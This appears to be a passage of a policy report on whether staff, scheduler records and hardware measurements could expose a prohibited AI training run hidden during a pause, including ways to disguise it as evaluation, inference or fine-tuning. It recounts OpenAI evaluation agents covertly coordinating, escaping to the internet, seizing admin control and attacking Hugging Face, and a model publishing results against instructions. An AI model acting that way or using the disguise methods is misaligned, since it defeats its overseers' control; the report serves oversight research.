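| Finance staff | Spending on chips and cloud services, perhaps by team | A breakdown by type of work that does not rely on the team's own description |
| Data-centre operator | Power, cooling and hardware repairs | The company's job records, or detailed measurements from the machines |
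| Cloud supplier | Rented machines, their maintenance, and the volume of storage and traffic | The customer's job records, or permission to inspect its software |

Of the employees in the table, the cluster engineer is best placed to find evidence of a prohibited run, because administrators can often open files that other users cannot. A researcher may be better at recognising a training program but have no permission to read it. Two employees could sometimes work out together what neither could alone. For example, if an engineer knows that one job has held 4,000 chips for three weeks, and a researcher knows that no permitted project needs so many, they have good reason to ask questions. Compartmentalization would make them less likely to share what they know.

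Cloud suppliers can have a lot of contact with a customer's machines and still learn little about the work. In 2021, OpenAI's software automatically read its supplier's notices of upcoming maintenance, such as a restart or a hardware replacement, and stopped sending new jobs to the affected machine, so nobody had to explain to the supplier what the machine was doing.

Staff who make jobs run faster may see more than anyone in the table except the cluster engineer. Wongpanich and colleagues measure the efficiency of Google's chips as the product of three fractions:

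- how much of the chips' time goes to jobs that have every chip they need;
- how much of that time produces progress that a job keeps, which for training means progress saved in a checkpoint;
- how close the program comes to its ideal speed, found by dividing the ideal running time by the actual one.

The analysts calculate the ideal running time from the mathematical operations in the program, and they used this measure on a set of Google's top 150 workloads. Because only training calculates changes to the weights, an analyst who can see these operations could check them against the job's description. If the team that submitted the job supplied its phase label, an analyst who saw only that label would be much easier to mislead. Summaries can hide even more. The published charts of Google's fleet compare groups of jobs called "Segment A", "Segment B" and "Segment C", and a colleague who saw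 only such a chart could not tell what any group was doing.

Employees who never look at a cluster may still notice changes in which models they can use. OpenAI temporarily withdrew one of its internal models after the model posted its test results on GitHub against instructions. An employee later publicly described the model as "well loved", so its users presumably noticed it was gone. According to Transformer, outsiders heard of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

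### What a scheduler shows to other users

By default, all Slurm users can see all information unless an administrator restricts it, according to the configuration manual from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. A researcher on such a cluster could list a prohibited run and see its owner, its size and how long it had been going. Burian (2021), in *Limit job detail in scontrol without limiting squeue*, a message to Slurm's mailing list, pointed out that the job details include the locations of the script and output files. Other users could therefore read any confidential information in a folder name. Folder names could expose a prohibited run even if its job name looked harmless.

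Administrators can restrict this view through a setting called PrivateData. They can separately hide information including other people's jobs, their total usage, the state of the machines, and reservations, which set machines aside in advance. Burian found the restriction on jobs too broad because it hid even the fact that other people had jobs in the queue. He wanted users to see the list of jobs without the details.

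How much a researcher would notice depends on what is hidden. If only jobs are hidden, they might still see that 500 machines were busy, but not whose job was on them. If the state of the machines is hidden too, they would know only that their own job was waiting. Total usage can also reveal a run. In *PrivateData* (kmorimoto, 2025), a support request to SchedMD, an administrator reported that one command now hid other users' jobs while another still listed everyone's usage. This is one person's report and may reflect a mistake in the settings, but on a cluster that behaved this way, 2.88 million GPU-hours under one name would be hard to overlook.

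Restrictions like these are normal. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)*, written for people who run computing centres, recommends hiding accounts, users, usage, jobs and events as a starting point. An employee who cannot see colleagues' jobs may simply work on a cluster whose administrators followed such advice. The same guide explains that Slurm can automatically delete old job and usage records on a schedule. An employee who checks the job list during a pause may therefore see jobs that are missing from the records a year later.

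PrivateData never hides anything from the machine's main administrator account or Slurm's own account. A developer using Slurm for a prohibited run would need the people who control those accounts to know about the run, believe a false label for it, or not look.

Other schedulers may differ from Slurm's default in what they let users see. Wongpanich and colleagues name Borg, Kubernetes and MAST as schedulers for large AI fleets. A company may also run some work outside its usual scheduler. OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) that Kubernetes handled most of its experiments, while its largest jobs managed cloud machines directly. A researcher who watched only the Kubernetes dashboards then would have missed the largest jobs, although nobody was hiding them. By 2021, OpenAI was describing its Kubernetes clusters as infrastructure for large models such as GPT-3. An attestation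 about a cluster's job list should therefore name the clusters it covers.

A dashboard can also make idle machines look busy. In 2021, OpenAI filled unused machines with low-priority placeholder jobs to keep its software from shutting them down to save money. Real work displaced the placeholders as soon as it arrived. An employee who saw only that every machine was occupied could have concluded that a large run was in progress when much of the cluster was idle.

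### What the code reveals

In November 2026, Reuters reported that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see details of many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The story, carried by The Indian Express, relies on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, as French-Owen had described in 2025. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, although OpenAI and one of the five said it had since restricted access to sensitive work.

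OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It added that the shared repository does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models, or their weights.

The two accounts are compatible, because employees could have been able to read about many projects but not the most closely guarded ones. A company carrying out a prohibited run would have strong reason to put it among the guarded projects, so an engineer's broad access to ordinary code is only modest evidence that she would have found the run.

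Code shows what a company's software can do, but not whether anyone is running it. A prohibited run might use the same training program as the last permitted one, so colleagues would see no changes. The settings for the run would reveal more, since they would specify the model, the data and the number of chips. If those settings were in a restricted repository, the shared one would contain only indirect clues, such as a change that lets a common tool handle a larger model.

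Such clues have become easier to find. The people who spoke to Reuters called the shared repository dense and complicated, which may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. An employee could use an agent to look for signs of an undisclosed run. Internal search tools can also find documents well outside an employee's own job. According to a court filing, an OpenAI engineer charged with planting a recording device had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. That case also suggests why a worried employee might hesitate to search for secret training projects, since the search could look like espionage to the security team.

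Employees may have less access now. One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. Someone questioning an OpenAI employee would need to ask what that person could access during the pause, because that may differ from what they could access a year earlier.

### The traces OpenAI missed

A record is useful only if somebody reads and understands it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. OpenAI's August technical report shows that parts of the company had seen warning signs for weeks.

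The agents worked in closed environments where they could get software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

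On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for ways to connect to other machines. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that it involved the message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. The next day, investigators found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and within two days agents had found another way onto the internet.

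Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it that day, apparently without suspecting its own agents. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

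Different people at OpenAI held different parts of the information. When the company repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board. An internal team had seen an agent use it about forty days earlier, and responders had come across it the week before. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that agents were able to read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

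Other companies have similar gaps in what their staff can see. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small deployments of their own without human knowledge or permission.

An employee with access to a revealing record may still not notice a prohibited run, because she must also look at the record and recognise what it means. Suppose, with invented figures, that she has a 50 percent chance of having access, a 50 percent chance of looking if she has access, and a 40 percent chance of recognising the run if she looks. Her overall chance of noticing it is then 10 percent, so her honest statement that she saw none would hardly change the 20 percent estimate used earlier. If she had access to everything, her statement would lower the estimate only to about 17 percent. If she also looked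 through the records deliberately, and knew enough about training to recognise a run nine times in ten, it would lower the estimate to about 2 percent. So it is worth asking an employee what she checked, as well as what she could have checked.

A prohibited run that trained for a month on thousands of chips would leave a larger and steadier trail than the agents did in the attack. But it would also look much more like ordinary work and might never set off a security alert, since a training job doesn't need to search for open connections or crash a shared service. There is also no sign that OpenAI's managers wanted to hide the attack from their staff, as managers would with a prohibited run. The responders on 27 June were free to investigate, and they traced the alert to the right job. They knew the job as an approved evaluation, which may have made what they found seem less alarming.

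## Could a prohibited run pass as evaluation, fine-tuning or inference?

The job that OpenAI's responders traced on 27 June really was an evaluation. A developer hiding a prohibited run would need colleagues to accept a false label just as readily. Whether they would depends on how closely the prohibited work resembles the kind of work the label describes. Suppose again that a developer uses 4,000 GPUs for thirty days, and that the job is pretraining but appears in the job list as something else.

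### What pretraining looks like

In a pretraining job, every GPU calculates corrections to the model's weights from its share of the text. No GPU can start the next step until they have all exchanged their corrections over the network. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes steps of about one second, with power use falling by roughly 30 percent during each exchange. At that pace, a thirty-day run would repeat the step about 2.6 million times, and the building's power use would rise and fall with each step.

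*SAKURAONE* (2026) analyses the jobs on a cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models. The larger jobs were mainly continued pretraining, or further pretraining of an existing model. Those on 17 to 32 machines had a median GPU utilisation of 98.4 percent. People also seem to end many such jobs by hand. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5 percent of the cluster's GPU time, partly because developers find it hard to predict how many steps a model will need.

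A checkpoint from pretraining is much bigger than a finished model because it also stores data for the optimizer, the part of the software that decides how far to adjust each weight. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) explains that a common training method needs 2 bytes of memory for each weight and another 12 for the optimizer. One model in the paper had 123 billion weights, so it would take up about 250 gigabytes when answering questions, but a checkpoint from which training could resume would need about 1.7 terabytes. A job that saved a checkpoint like this every four hours and deleted none would write about 310 terabytes in thirty days.

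A pretraining job reads text that data engineers prepared beforehand, and it has no users. Until the model is ready, the job produces only checkpoints, their test results and a record of how well the model predicts text.

### Evaluation

Hu and colleagues' study of Shanghai AI Laboratory separates the kinds of work unusually clearly, though its data are old, covering six months of 2023. On Kalos, a cluster of 2,416 GPUs, evaluations made up 92.9 percent of the jobs but used 0.8 percent of the GPU time. Pretraining made up 3.2 percent of the jobs and used 94.0 percent of the GPU time. The average pretraining job used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation. An evaluation typically ran on fewer than four GPUs, while a pretraining job often needed more than 100.

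Hu and colleagues closely followed one evaluation that tested a model with 7 billion weights on a set of programming problems. It took less than four minutes. The job spent the first 29.5 percent of that time loading the model and preparing the problems. For the last 19 percent, the GPU was idle while other processors checked whether the model's programs worked. The GPU was producing answers for only about half of the time, and the job ended when the problems ran out.

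Pretraining on 4,000 GPUs would look very different from the evaluations in Kalos. Even if every GPU in Kalos had been busy for all six months, the evaluations would have used only about 85,000 GPU-hours in total. The hypothetical run would need 2.88 million, about 34 times as many. It would also save large checkpoints and produce few test results.

A prohibited training run labeled as evaluation would also fail differently from real evaluations. Only 6.7 percent of the evaluations on Kalos ran into errors, and none of those errors came from a broken GPU or a broken link between GPUs. Long pretraining jobs had such faults repeatedly, and developers took turns being on call to restart them. An engineer who had to restart the same "evaluation" several times in a month after hardware faults would have good reason to ask what it was.

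A leading developer's evaluations in 2026 are probably much larger than the laboratory's were in 2023, because testing an AI agent can mean letting it work for hours on each task. A colleague who knew this might accept that a job using a few hundred GPUs for several days was an evaluation. Thousands of GPUs working in step for a month would still be hard to explain as one, because GPUs running separate test questions don't need to exchange corrections.

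A job's size is most revealing when pretraining is paused. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examines 3,079 pretraining jobs, each on at least 128 GPUs, that ran over five months on a cluster shared by several teams. One more large job on such a cluster would normally attract little attention. If pretraining had stopped, no such jobs should be running, so one would stand out to anyone who looked.

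A false name could also distort a summary of the cluster's work. Hu and colleagues sorted their jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as job names. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) sorts academic jobs by keywords. Either method could count a pretraining job with "eval" in its name as evaluation. Anyone who knew last month's figures might still notice that evaluation had suddenly become one of the company's largest uses of GPUs.

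### Inference

Real inference can occupy thousands of GPUs for months, so size alone would not reveal a pretraining run labeled as inference, but the way its GPUs work together would. A company serves customers from many separate copies of a model, each on a small group of GPUs, and the copies don't need to exchange weight updates. If one machine fails, the other copies keep running, whereas one failure can halt an entire pretraining job.

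Customers also send requests unevenly. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a day of traffic from Microsoft in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. In one five-minute period, the busiest second had more than four times the average for that period. Because companies install enough GPUs for such peaks, many sit partly idle. When the researchers replayed a day of real requests on eight GPUs, the processors were only 18.9 percent busy on average. A service that ran constantly near its limit, even when its customers were asleep, would puzzle the engineers responsible for it. Finance staff could also check whether revenue from paying customers was roughly in line with the number of GPUs serving them.

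Inference for the company's own use is a better cover story, because there are no customers to count. A company might run a model around the clock to write training examples or code, which can keep GPUs fully busy. At OpenAI, the share of computing used to write internal code has grown rapidly. A colleague in finance would have little reason to doubt a large figure for "internal inference".

Internal inference should produce text, code or scores for a team that asked for them and uses them. If nobody could name that team, or if the job's storage filled with checkpoints instead of these outputs, the inference label would be doubtful.

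### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

The contrast is much weaker if the prohibited run is RL. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) measured four phases in each RL training step: generating attempts, scoring them, updating the weights, and sending the new weights to the machines that generate the next attempts.

In an evaluation, as in reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores. A colleague who saw only that could not tell whether the scores would go into a report or be used to update the model. Knowing which programs were running would not settle it either. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually generate the attempts for reinforcement learning with the same software that runs finished models.

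The attempts often take most of the time. Gholipour et al. found that they took 49 to 58 percent of each step. *RollPacker* (2025) gives about 70 percent for attempts and 21 to 23 percent for updates. *History Rhymes* (2025) gives 84 to 91 percent for attempts, and more than 95 percent when the model could write answers of 32,000 tokens or longer. These studies used different models, tasks and hardware, so their figures are not directly comparable, but *History Rhymes* suggests that RL looks more like inference as models reason for longer.

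The share of time spent on updates affects how likely a casual check is to catch one. A colleague who looks at the job at five random moments has a 29 percent chance of missing every update if updates take 22 percent of the time, and a 77 percent chance if they take 5 percent. A continuous record of the job would show the updates in either case.

The phases can also take place on different machines. ROSE, Gao and colleagues' system, generates some of the attempts on GPUs already serving customers, and a separate cluster updates the weights. They note that different teams in the same organisation usually operate the two clusters. They tested the system with at most 48 GPUs for training and 64 for serving, so their work doesn't show what the largest developers do. In a company that worked this way, the serving team could truthfully say that its cluster ran only inference, even though part of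 an RL run took place on it.

Several traces of training would remain, the clearest being the delivery of new weights. A model that serves customers normally keeps the same weights for weeks or months, whereas in RL the machines that generate attempts receive new ones after each update. Zhou and colleagues found that a step typically takes minutes and can take more than an hour, so updated weights might arrive many times a day. Each transfer can be short (ROSE kept it within 20 seconds on a fairly slow connection), so someone who saw only the day's total network traffic could miss it.

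RL requests also differ from customer requests. An RL step sends a whole batch together, while customers send requests at different times. In one of Zhou and colleagues' jobs, the model attempted each task 16 times. In the mathematics training they studied, questions averaged about 127 tokens and answers about 9,800, while earlier studies of customer traffic found long requests and short answers. An evaluation can have the same pattern, so these signs are better evidence against the label "customer inference" than against "evaluation".

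Scores might reveal that a job labeled as evaluation is really training. If a team repeatedly tests the same model on similar tasks, the scores should vary around a steady level, but if they keep rising for days, the model is probably changing. The team running the job would see the rise at once, but other staff would need access to the scores.

Finally, an RL run has to save checkpoints, and it may need many machines besides the GPUs. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a run that trained an agent to use a computer. The run used 512 GPUs for about five days, or about 61,000 GPU-hours, which is roughly 2% of the hypothetical pretraining run. The agent worked in 2,000 virtual machines (simulated computers), and the part of the cluster that updated the weights was comparatively idle while it waited for attempts to finish. An evaluation of the same agent might use the same virtual machines, so an engineer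 who maintained them would have no particular reason to suspect training.

The overlap matters most when a pause stops some RL but permits evaluation, as OpenAI's did in August. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules.

### Fine-tuning

Legitimate fine-tuning, like pretraining, updates weights, exchanges gradients between GPUs and saves checkpoints from which training can resume. It may even use the same program. A cluster engineer who proved that a job was changing a model could therefore rule out evaluation and inference, but not fine-tuning. To tell whether the job was prohibited, she would need to know how much data it was using, which model it started from and what the result was for.

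In an extreme case, the amount of data a job processes can show that it isn't fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP for each weight and each token of data. Suppose the hypothetical job trains a model with 100 billion weights, and each of its 4,000 GPUs completes 400 trillion operations a second. In thirty days it would process about 7 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens would take the same GPUs a little over six minutes. A researcher who knew the size of the model and the number of GPUs could do this calculation without seeing any code, and would conclude that a month of "fine-tuning" on that cluster was really pretraining.

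Smaller jobs are harder to judge because honest fine-tuning varies so much in size. The main collection in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a set of GPU power measurements, uses fine-tuning data with at most 52,000 examples. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a much larger effort to adapt a model to Indian languages. It reports about 35,000 GPU-hours for continued pretraining, about half that (17,205) for fine-tuning on chosen examples, and 763 for RL, excluding tests and discarded runs.

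Continued pretraining is hard to classify. It starts from an existing model, like fine-tuning, but uses a lot of general text, like pretraining. If a pause banned pretraining and permitted fine-tuning without defining either, a developer could call the 35,000 GPU-hours "fine-tuning" and claim to be telling the truth. A colleague who knew every technical detail might still not know whether the run was prohibited.

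A limit on scale would help only if it applied to the total computing used by a series of fine-tuning jobs. Each job can start from the previous job's checkpoint, and together they may use far more computing than any one of them. An engineer who saw each job separately could honestly report that all of them were small. To add up their computing, someone would have to trace which checkpoint each job started from, and those records may belong to a restricted project.

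Whether a run breaks a rule about purpose, such as OpenAI's August limit on RL for models it meant to release, depends even less on anything an engineer can measure. The best evidence would be plans, messages and the memories of people who heard why the work began.

Some prohibited work is so small that any of the three labels would fit. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher concludes that nobody could reliably find every group of chips that small worldwide. Inside a company, a cluster engineer could see such a job but would have no reason to single it out. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a developer would eventually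 have to test them at a larger scale, which people are more likely to notice.

### Can measurements identify the work?

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a set of chips is running from measurements such as power draw or network traffic. It could help an outside inspector, or a colleague who can see a job but isn't allowed to read its code.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a dataset that Tang and colleagues published in 2022, with technical measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on an academic cluster. Programs trained on these data told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Telling training from inference is a different task, though, and the cluster's users had no reason to disguise their work.

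More recently, Gargiulo (2026) studied training directly in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, using a current probe on a single Nvidia H200 GPU to make 930 five-second recordings. A classifier separated training, inference and work unrelated to AI with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. Weight updates, which training requires and inference does not, were particularly easy to recognise. But a test on one GPU cannot capture the communication between thousands of GPUs, and few employees could attach a probe to the company's hardware.

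Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took measurements that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, a figure that appears to include disguised jobs similar to ones the classifier had learned from. It was 97.6 percent accurate on honest jobs of a kind it had not seen before.

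Even with these figures, a classifier would raise many false alarms on a cluster with many small jobs. Rahman and Tajdari report that theirs wrongly flagged about 3 percent of work that was not training. If that rate held on Kalos, the roughly 18,600 evaluations there would have produced nearly 570 false alarms in six months. Checking only jobs that use hundreds of GPUs would remove almost all of these false alarms and would still cover a large pretraining run.

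Kimpson and colleagues looked for the one-second rhythm of pretraining in the power supply to a whole data centre. When the operator made no attempt to hide it, their method detected at least 96 percent of large training runs from five minutes of power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a data centre with no such run would set off about three false alarms a day, so they also developed a stricter test that combines results over a longer period. All the power data came from simulations, and they built the inference part themselves without checking it against real traffic.

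Kimpson and colleagues' method detects a rhythm, but they warn that bulk evaluation may produce a similar one. Permitted fine-tuning may too, since in their model it repeats its steps 0.3 to 0.7 times a second, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 for larger training runs. The method cannot identify which job caused a rhythm or how big that job was. RL might go undetected for much of the time because generating attempts has no such regular cycle, though they did not include RL in their simulated workloads.

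None of these classifiers distinguishes permitted fine-tuning from prohibited training, which is the distinction that matters most for the fine-tuning label. Rahman and Tajdari rightly counted fine-tuning as training, since it changes a model. But during a pause that allowed fine-tuning, even a perfectly accurate classifier of this kind would flag both permitted and prohibited jobs.

### When the operator tries to mislead

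A developer hiding a prohibited training run would disguise it, so Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining their classifier to recognise them. The classifier learned to detect every type of disguise it was trained on. Its average accuracy was about 95 percent on new types, but fell to between 43 and 87 percent on disguises whose designers had been able to study the classifier. Training spread over several GPUs was harder to hide than training on one, but the largest group Rahman and Tajdari tested had eight.

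Rahman and Tajdari also assumed that the measurements were genuine, and they acknowledge that their results hold only if secure hardware prevents falsification. A company that owns its GPUs controls the software that reports their power and memory use, so it could falsify those figures. Without secure hardware, an employee who relied on the company's monitoring would be trusting the people who maintain it.

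A meter outside the company's control avoids part of this problem. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, most of the eight disguises made little difference. The most effective one hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of measurements still exposed at least 87 percent of runs. In a small experiment on a real GPU, that disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 percent. If the same increase applied to the hypothetical run, it would take about 58 days instead of 30, or need about 7,700 GPUs. Either change would make the run more noticeable to the people who work on the cluster.

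Two broader assessments are more cautious about classification. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it "likely difficult" to identify a chip's activity from measurements such as power when a government is trying to deceive the inspectors. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then learn what the operator's real jobs look like. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list predicting a job's power use and other physical signs as an unsolved research problem. They expect people to be able to get around such technical checks until there is substantial progress.

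Both assessments came before the 2026 experiments, and Baker also co-authored the data-centre simulations. The newer results make classification look more promising, but they do not refute the earlier doubts, because nobody has yet reported a test against a determined operator on a real cluster of thousands of GPUs. The opponents in both assessments are also governments, which have more resources than a company. A company would also have to hide the run from its own engineers, who, unlike a power meter, can ask what a job is for and notice when the answer makes no sense.

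### Who would doubt each label

The table applies to the hypothetical pretraining run, with 4,000 GPUs working together for a month.

| False label | Who would find it implausible | What would look wrong to them | What might still reassure them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Cluster engineers, and researchers who run evaluations | Thousands of GPUs exchange data for weeks, and few test results appear | A claim that the company is testing agents on an unusually large scale |
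| Inference for customers | Engineers who run the service, and finance or product staff | No customers or revenue account for the GPUs, and one fault stops them all | A claim that the inference is for internal use |
| Internal inference | Storage engineers, and the team supposedly using the results | Checkpoints pile up, and nobody receives any text or code | A claim that a restricted project uses the results |
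| Fine-tuning | Researchers and data engineers who know the model's size and its data | The job reads trillions of tokens | A rule that sets no limit on the size of fine-tuning |

A cluster engineer would probably reject the evaluation label first, because the job's size and length alone could be enough to rule it out. She could also reject either inference label if she saw how the GPUs exchanged data or what the job saved. Both kinds of label would be harder to reject for a prohibited RL run, and she would need to see the updates or the new weights. She would be least able to challenge the fine-tuning label on her own. Most of the people who know a job's starting checkpoint, data and purpose are working on it, and in a concealed project they would already know the secret.

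## How large would a hidden run be beside the company's ordinary computing?

A false label can mislead colleagues about what a job is for, but the job still needs the same number of operations. Someone who adds up the company's chips and their reported uses might find that more chips are busy than those uses explain, even without knowing the purpose of any single job. A prohibited run would be easier to find this way if it were large relative to the company's other computing.

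### From operations to chips

A short formula gives the number of chips a run needs:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds)

A hidden run might use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest estimate that Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, had published for the training of any model as of September 2025. More recent runs may be larger.

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at a numerical precision common in training. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other. If the run achieves 40 percent of the peak, each chip completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the run takes 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 350 million H100-hours. To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), the developer would need about 161,000 H100s.

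If the company also has one million H100s, the run would occupy 16 percent of the fleet for three months. Smaller runs need proportionally fewer chips.

| Size of run | H100-hours | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of one million H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 347 million | 161,000 | 16% | 234 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 32,000 | 3.2% | 47 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 3,200 | 0.32% | 4.7 megawatts |

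The power column uses 1,453 watts per H100, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That figure includes servers and other computing equipment but not cooling. Newer chips need less power for the same work. With Nvidia's GB200, the largest run would draw about 133 megawatts.

The job in the earlier examples, which runs on 4,000 GPUs for thirty days, uses about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half as much as the smallest run in the table.

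These figures depend on the assumptions. If the job achieved 30 percent of peak speed, the largest run would need about 214,000 chips, and at 50 percent it would need about 129,000. Training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast, could roughly halve the number of chips needed. If the developer spread the largest run over a year, it would occupy about 40,000 chips, or 4 percent of the fleet, but it would use the same 350 million chip-hours, and colleagues would have four times as long to notice it.

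### How many chips the companies have

A realistic fleet for a leading developer at the end of 2025 is one million H100-equivalents, meaning it has the same computing power as one million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses this unit to estimate how much computing five developers were using that December, including rented chips. The last three columns below show what share of each fleet the three runs would occupy for 90 days.

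| Developer | H100-equivalents, middle estimate | 90 percent range | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 14% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 3.2% | 0.32% |
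| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 26% | 5.2% | 0.52% |

The largest run would take a quarter of SpaceXAI's chips but less than a tenth of OpenAI's. It would be even harder to find among a parent company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google as a whole has about 5 million H100-equivalents, and the run would occupy about 3 percent of them.

These fleets have grown since. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic effectively paid about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent in 2024. At that price, the largest run would cost about $680 million, or 7 percent of Anthropic's spending in that quarter of 2026. The 10^25 run would cost about $14 million, or 0.14 percent.

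Rapid growth can also remove one clue that employees might otherwise notice, which is longer waits for their computing jobs. A fleet of one million chips that quadruples in a year gains about 400,000 in the first 90 days, more than twice what the largest run needs. If the run used only new chips, existing jobs would not have to wait longer, and a researcher could truthfully report no unusual delays while the company was breaking its pause.

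### Research, final training and customers

AI companies use much of their computing to serve users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 are $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives more recent figures from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill. The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 percent.

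Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and generating training data.

These proportions give a rough idea of how many chips a real pause would free. If a company with one million H100s used half of them for research, and final training took a tenth of that half, final training would occupy an average of 50,000 chips over a year. A prohibited run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000, so it could fit on chips that staff were used to seeing busy. The 5 × 10^26 run would need about three times the average. But final training comes in bursts, and the company's last run may have been just as large.

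Someone questioning an employee could therefore ask what the chips from the most recent final run are doing now. At Anthropic, many people might notice the effects of an honest pause. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", and chips that stopped training could serve some of that demand. If the shortage was just as bad two months into a pause, the staff who serve customers would have reason to ask where the chips had gone, though the company could truthfully answer that it had given them to permitted research.

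A prohibited run could produce an important model without being the company's largest. GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more on GPT-5 in total, including experiments. A developer that had finished its experiments before a pause would have to hide only the final run. Otherwise, it would also have to hide any remaining experiments that the pause prohibited, which could take far more chip time than the run itself.

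### Dividing the run among teams

If the developer divided the largest run equally among ten teams, each team would use about 16,000 chips, or 1.6 percent of the fleet, which might pass as a large research project. But together the teams would still use 161,000 chips and draw 234 megawatts, and someone would still have to combine their work into one model.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this kind of division "compute structuring". They borrow the term from finance, where people try to hide a large payment by dividing it into smaller ones, each below the amount a bank has to report. Banks respond by adding up a customer's payments, and Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers do the same with computing jobs.

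A developer can split a run over time, as in the chain of fine-tuning jobs described earlier, perhaps using a different account or provider for each job. It can also split the run across several simultaneous jobs, each training a copy of the model on its own share of the data. The jobs regularly exchange updates to keep the copies similar.

Under the proposal, a provider compares each job's total operations, speed, and bandwidth between machines with a threshold for each. It classifies a job that exceeds all three thresholds as training, and a job that exceeds one or two as possible training. The provider then adds up the operations of each customer's suspicious jobs, combining jobs that follow one another, and simultaneous jobs if they exchange more than a set amount of data. A customer is inspected if this total exceeds the legal limit, or if its jobs together run fast enough to train a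 leading model within about three or four years.

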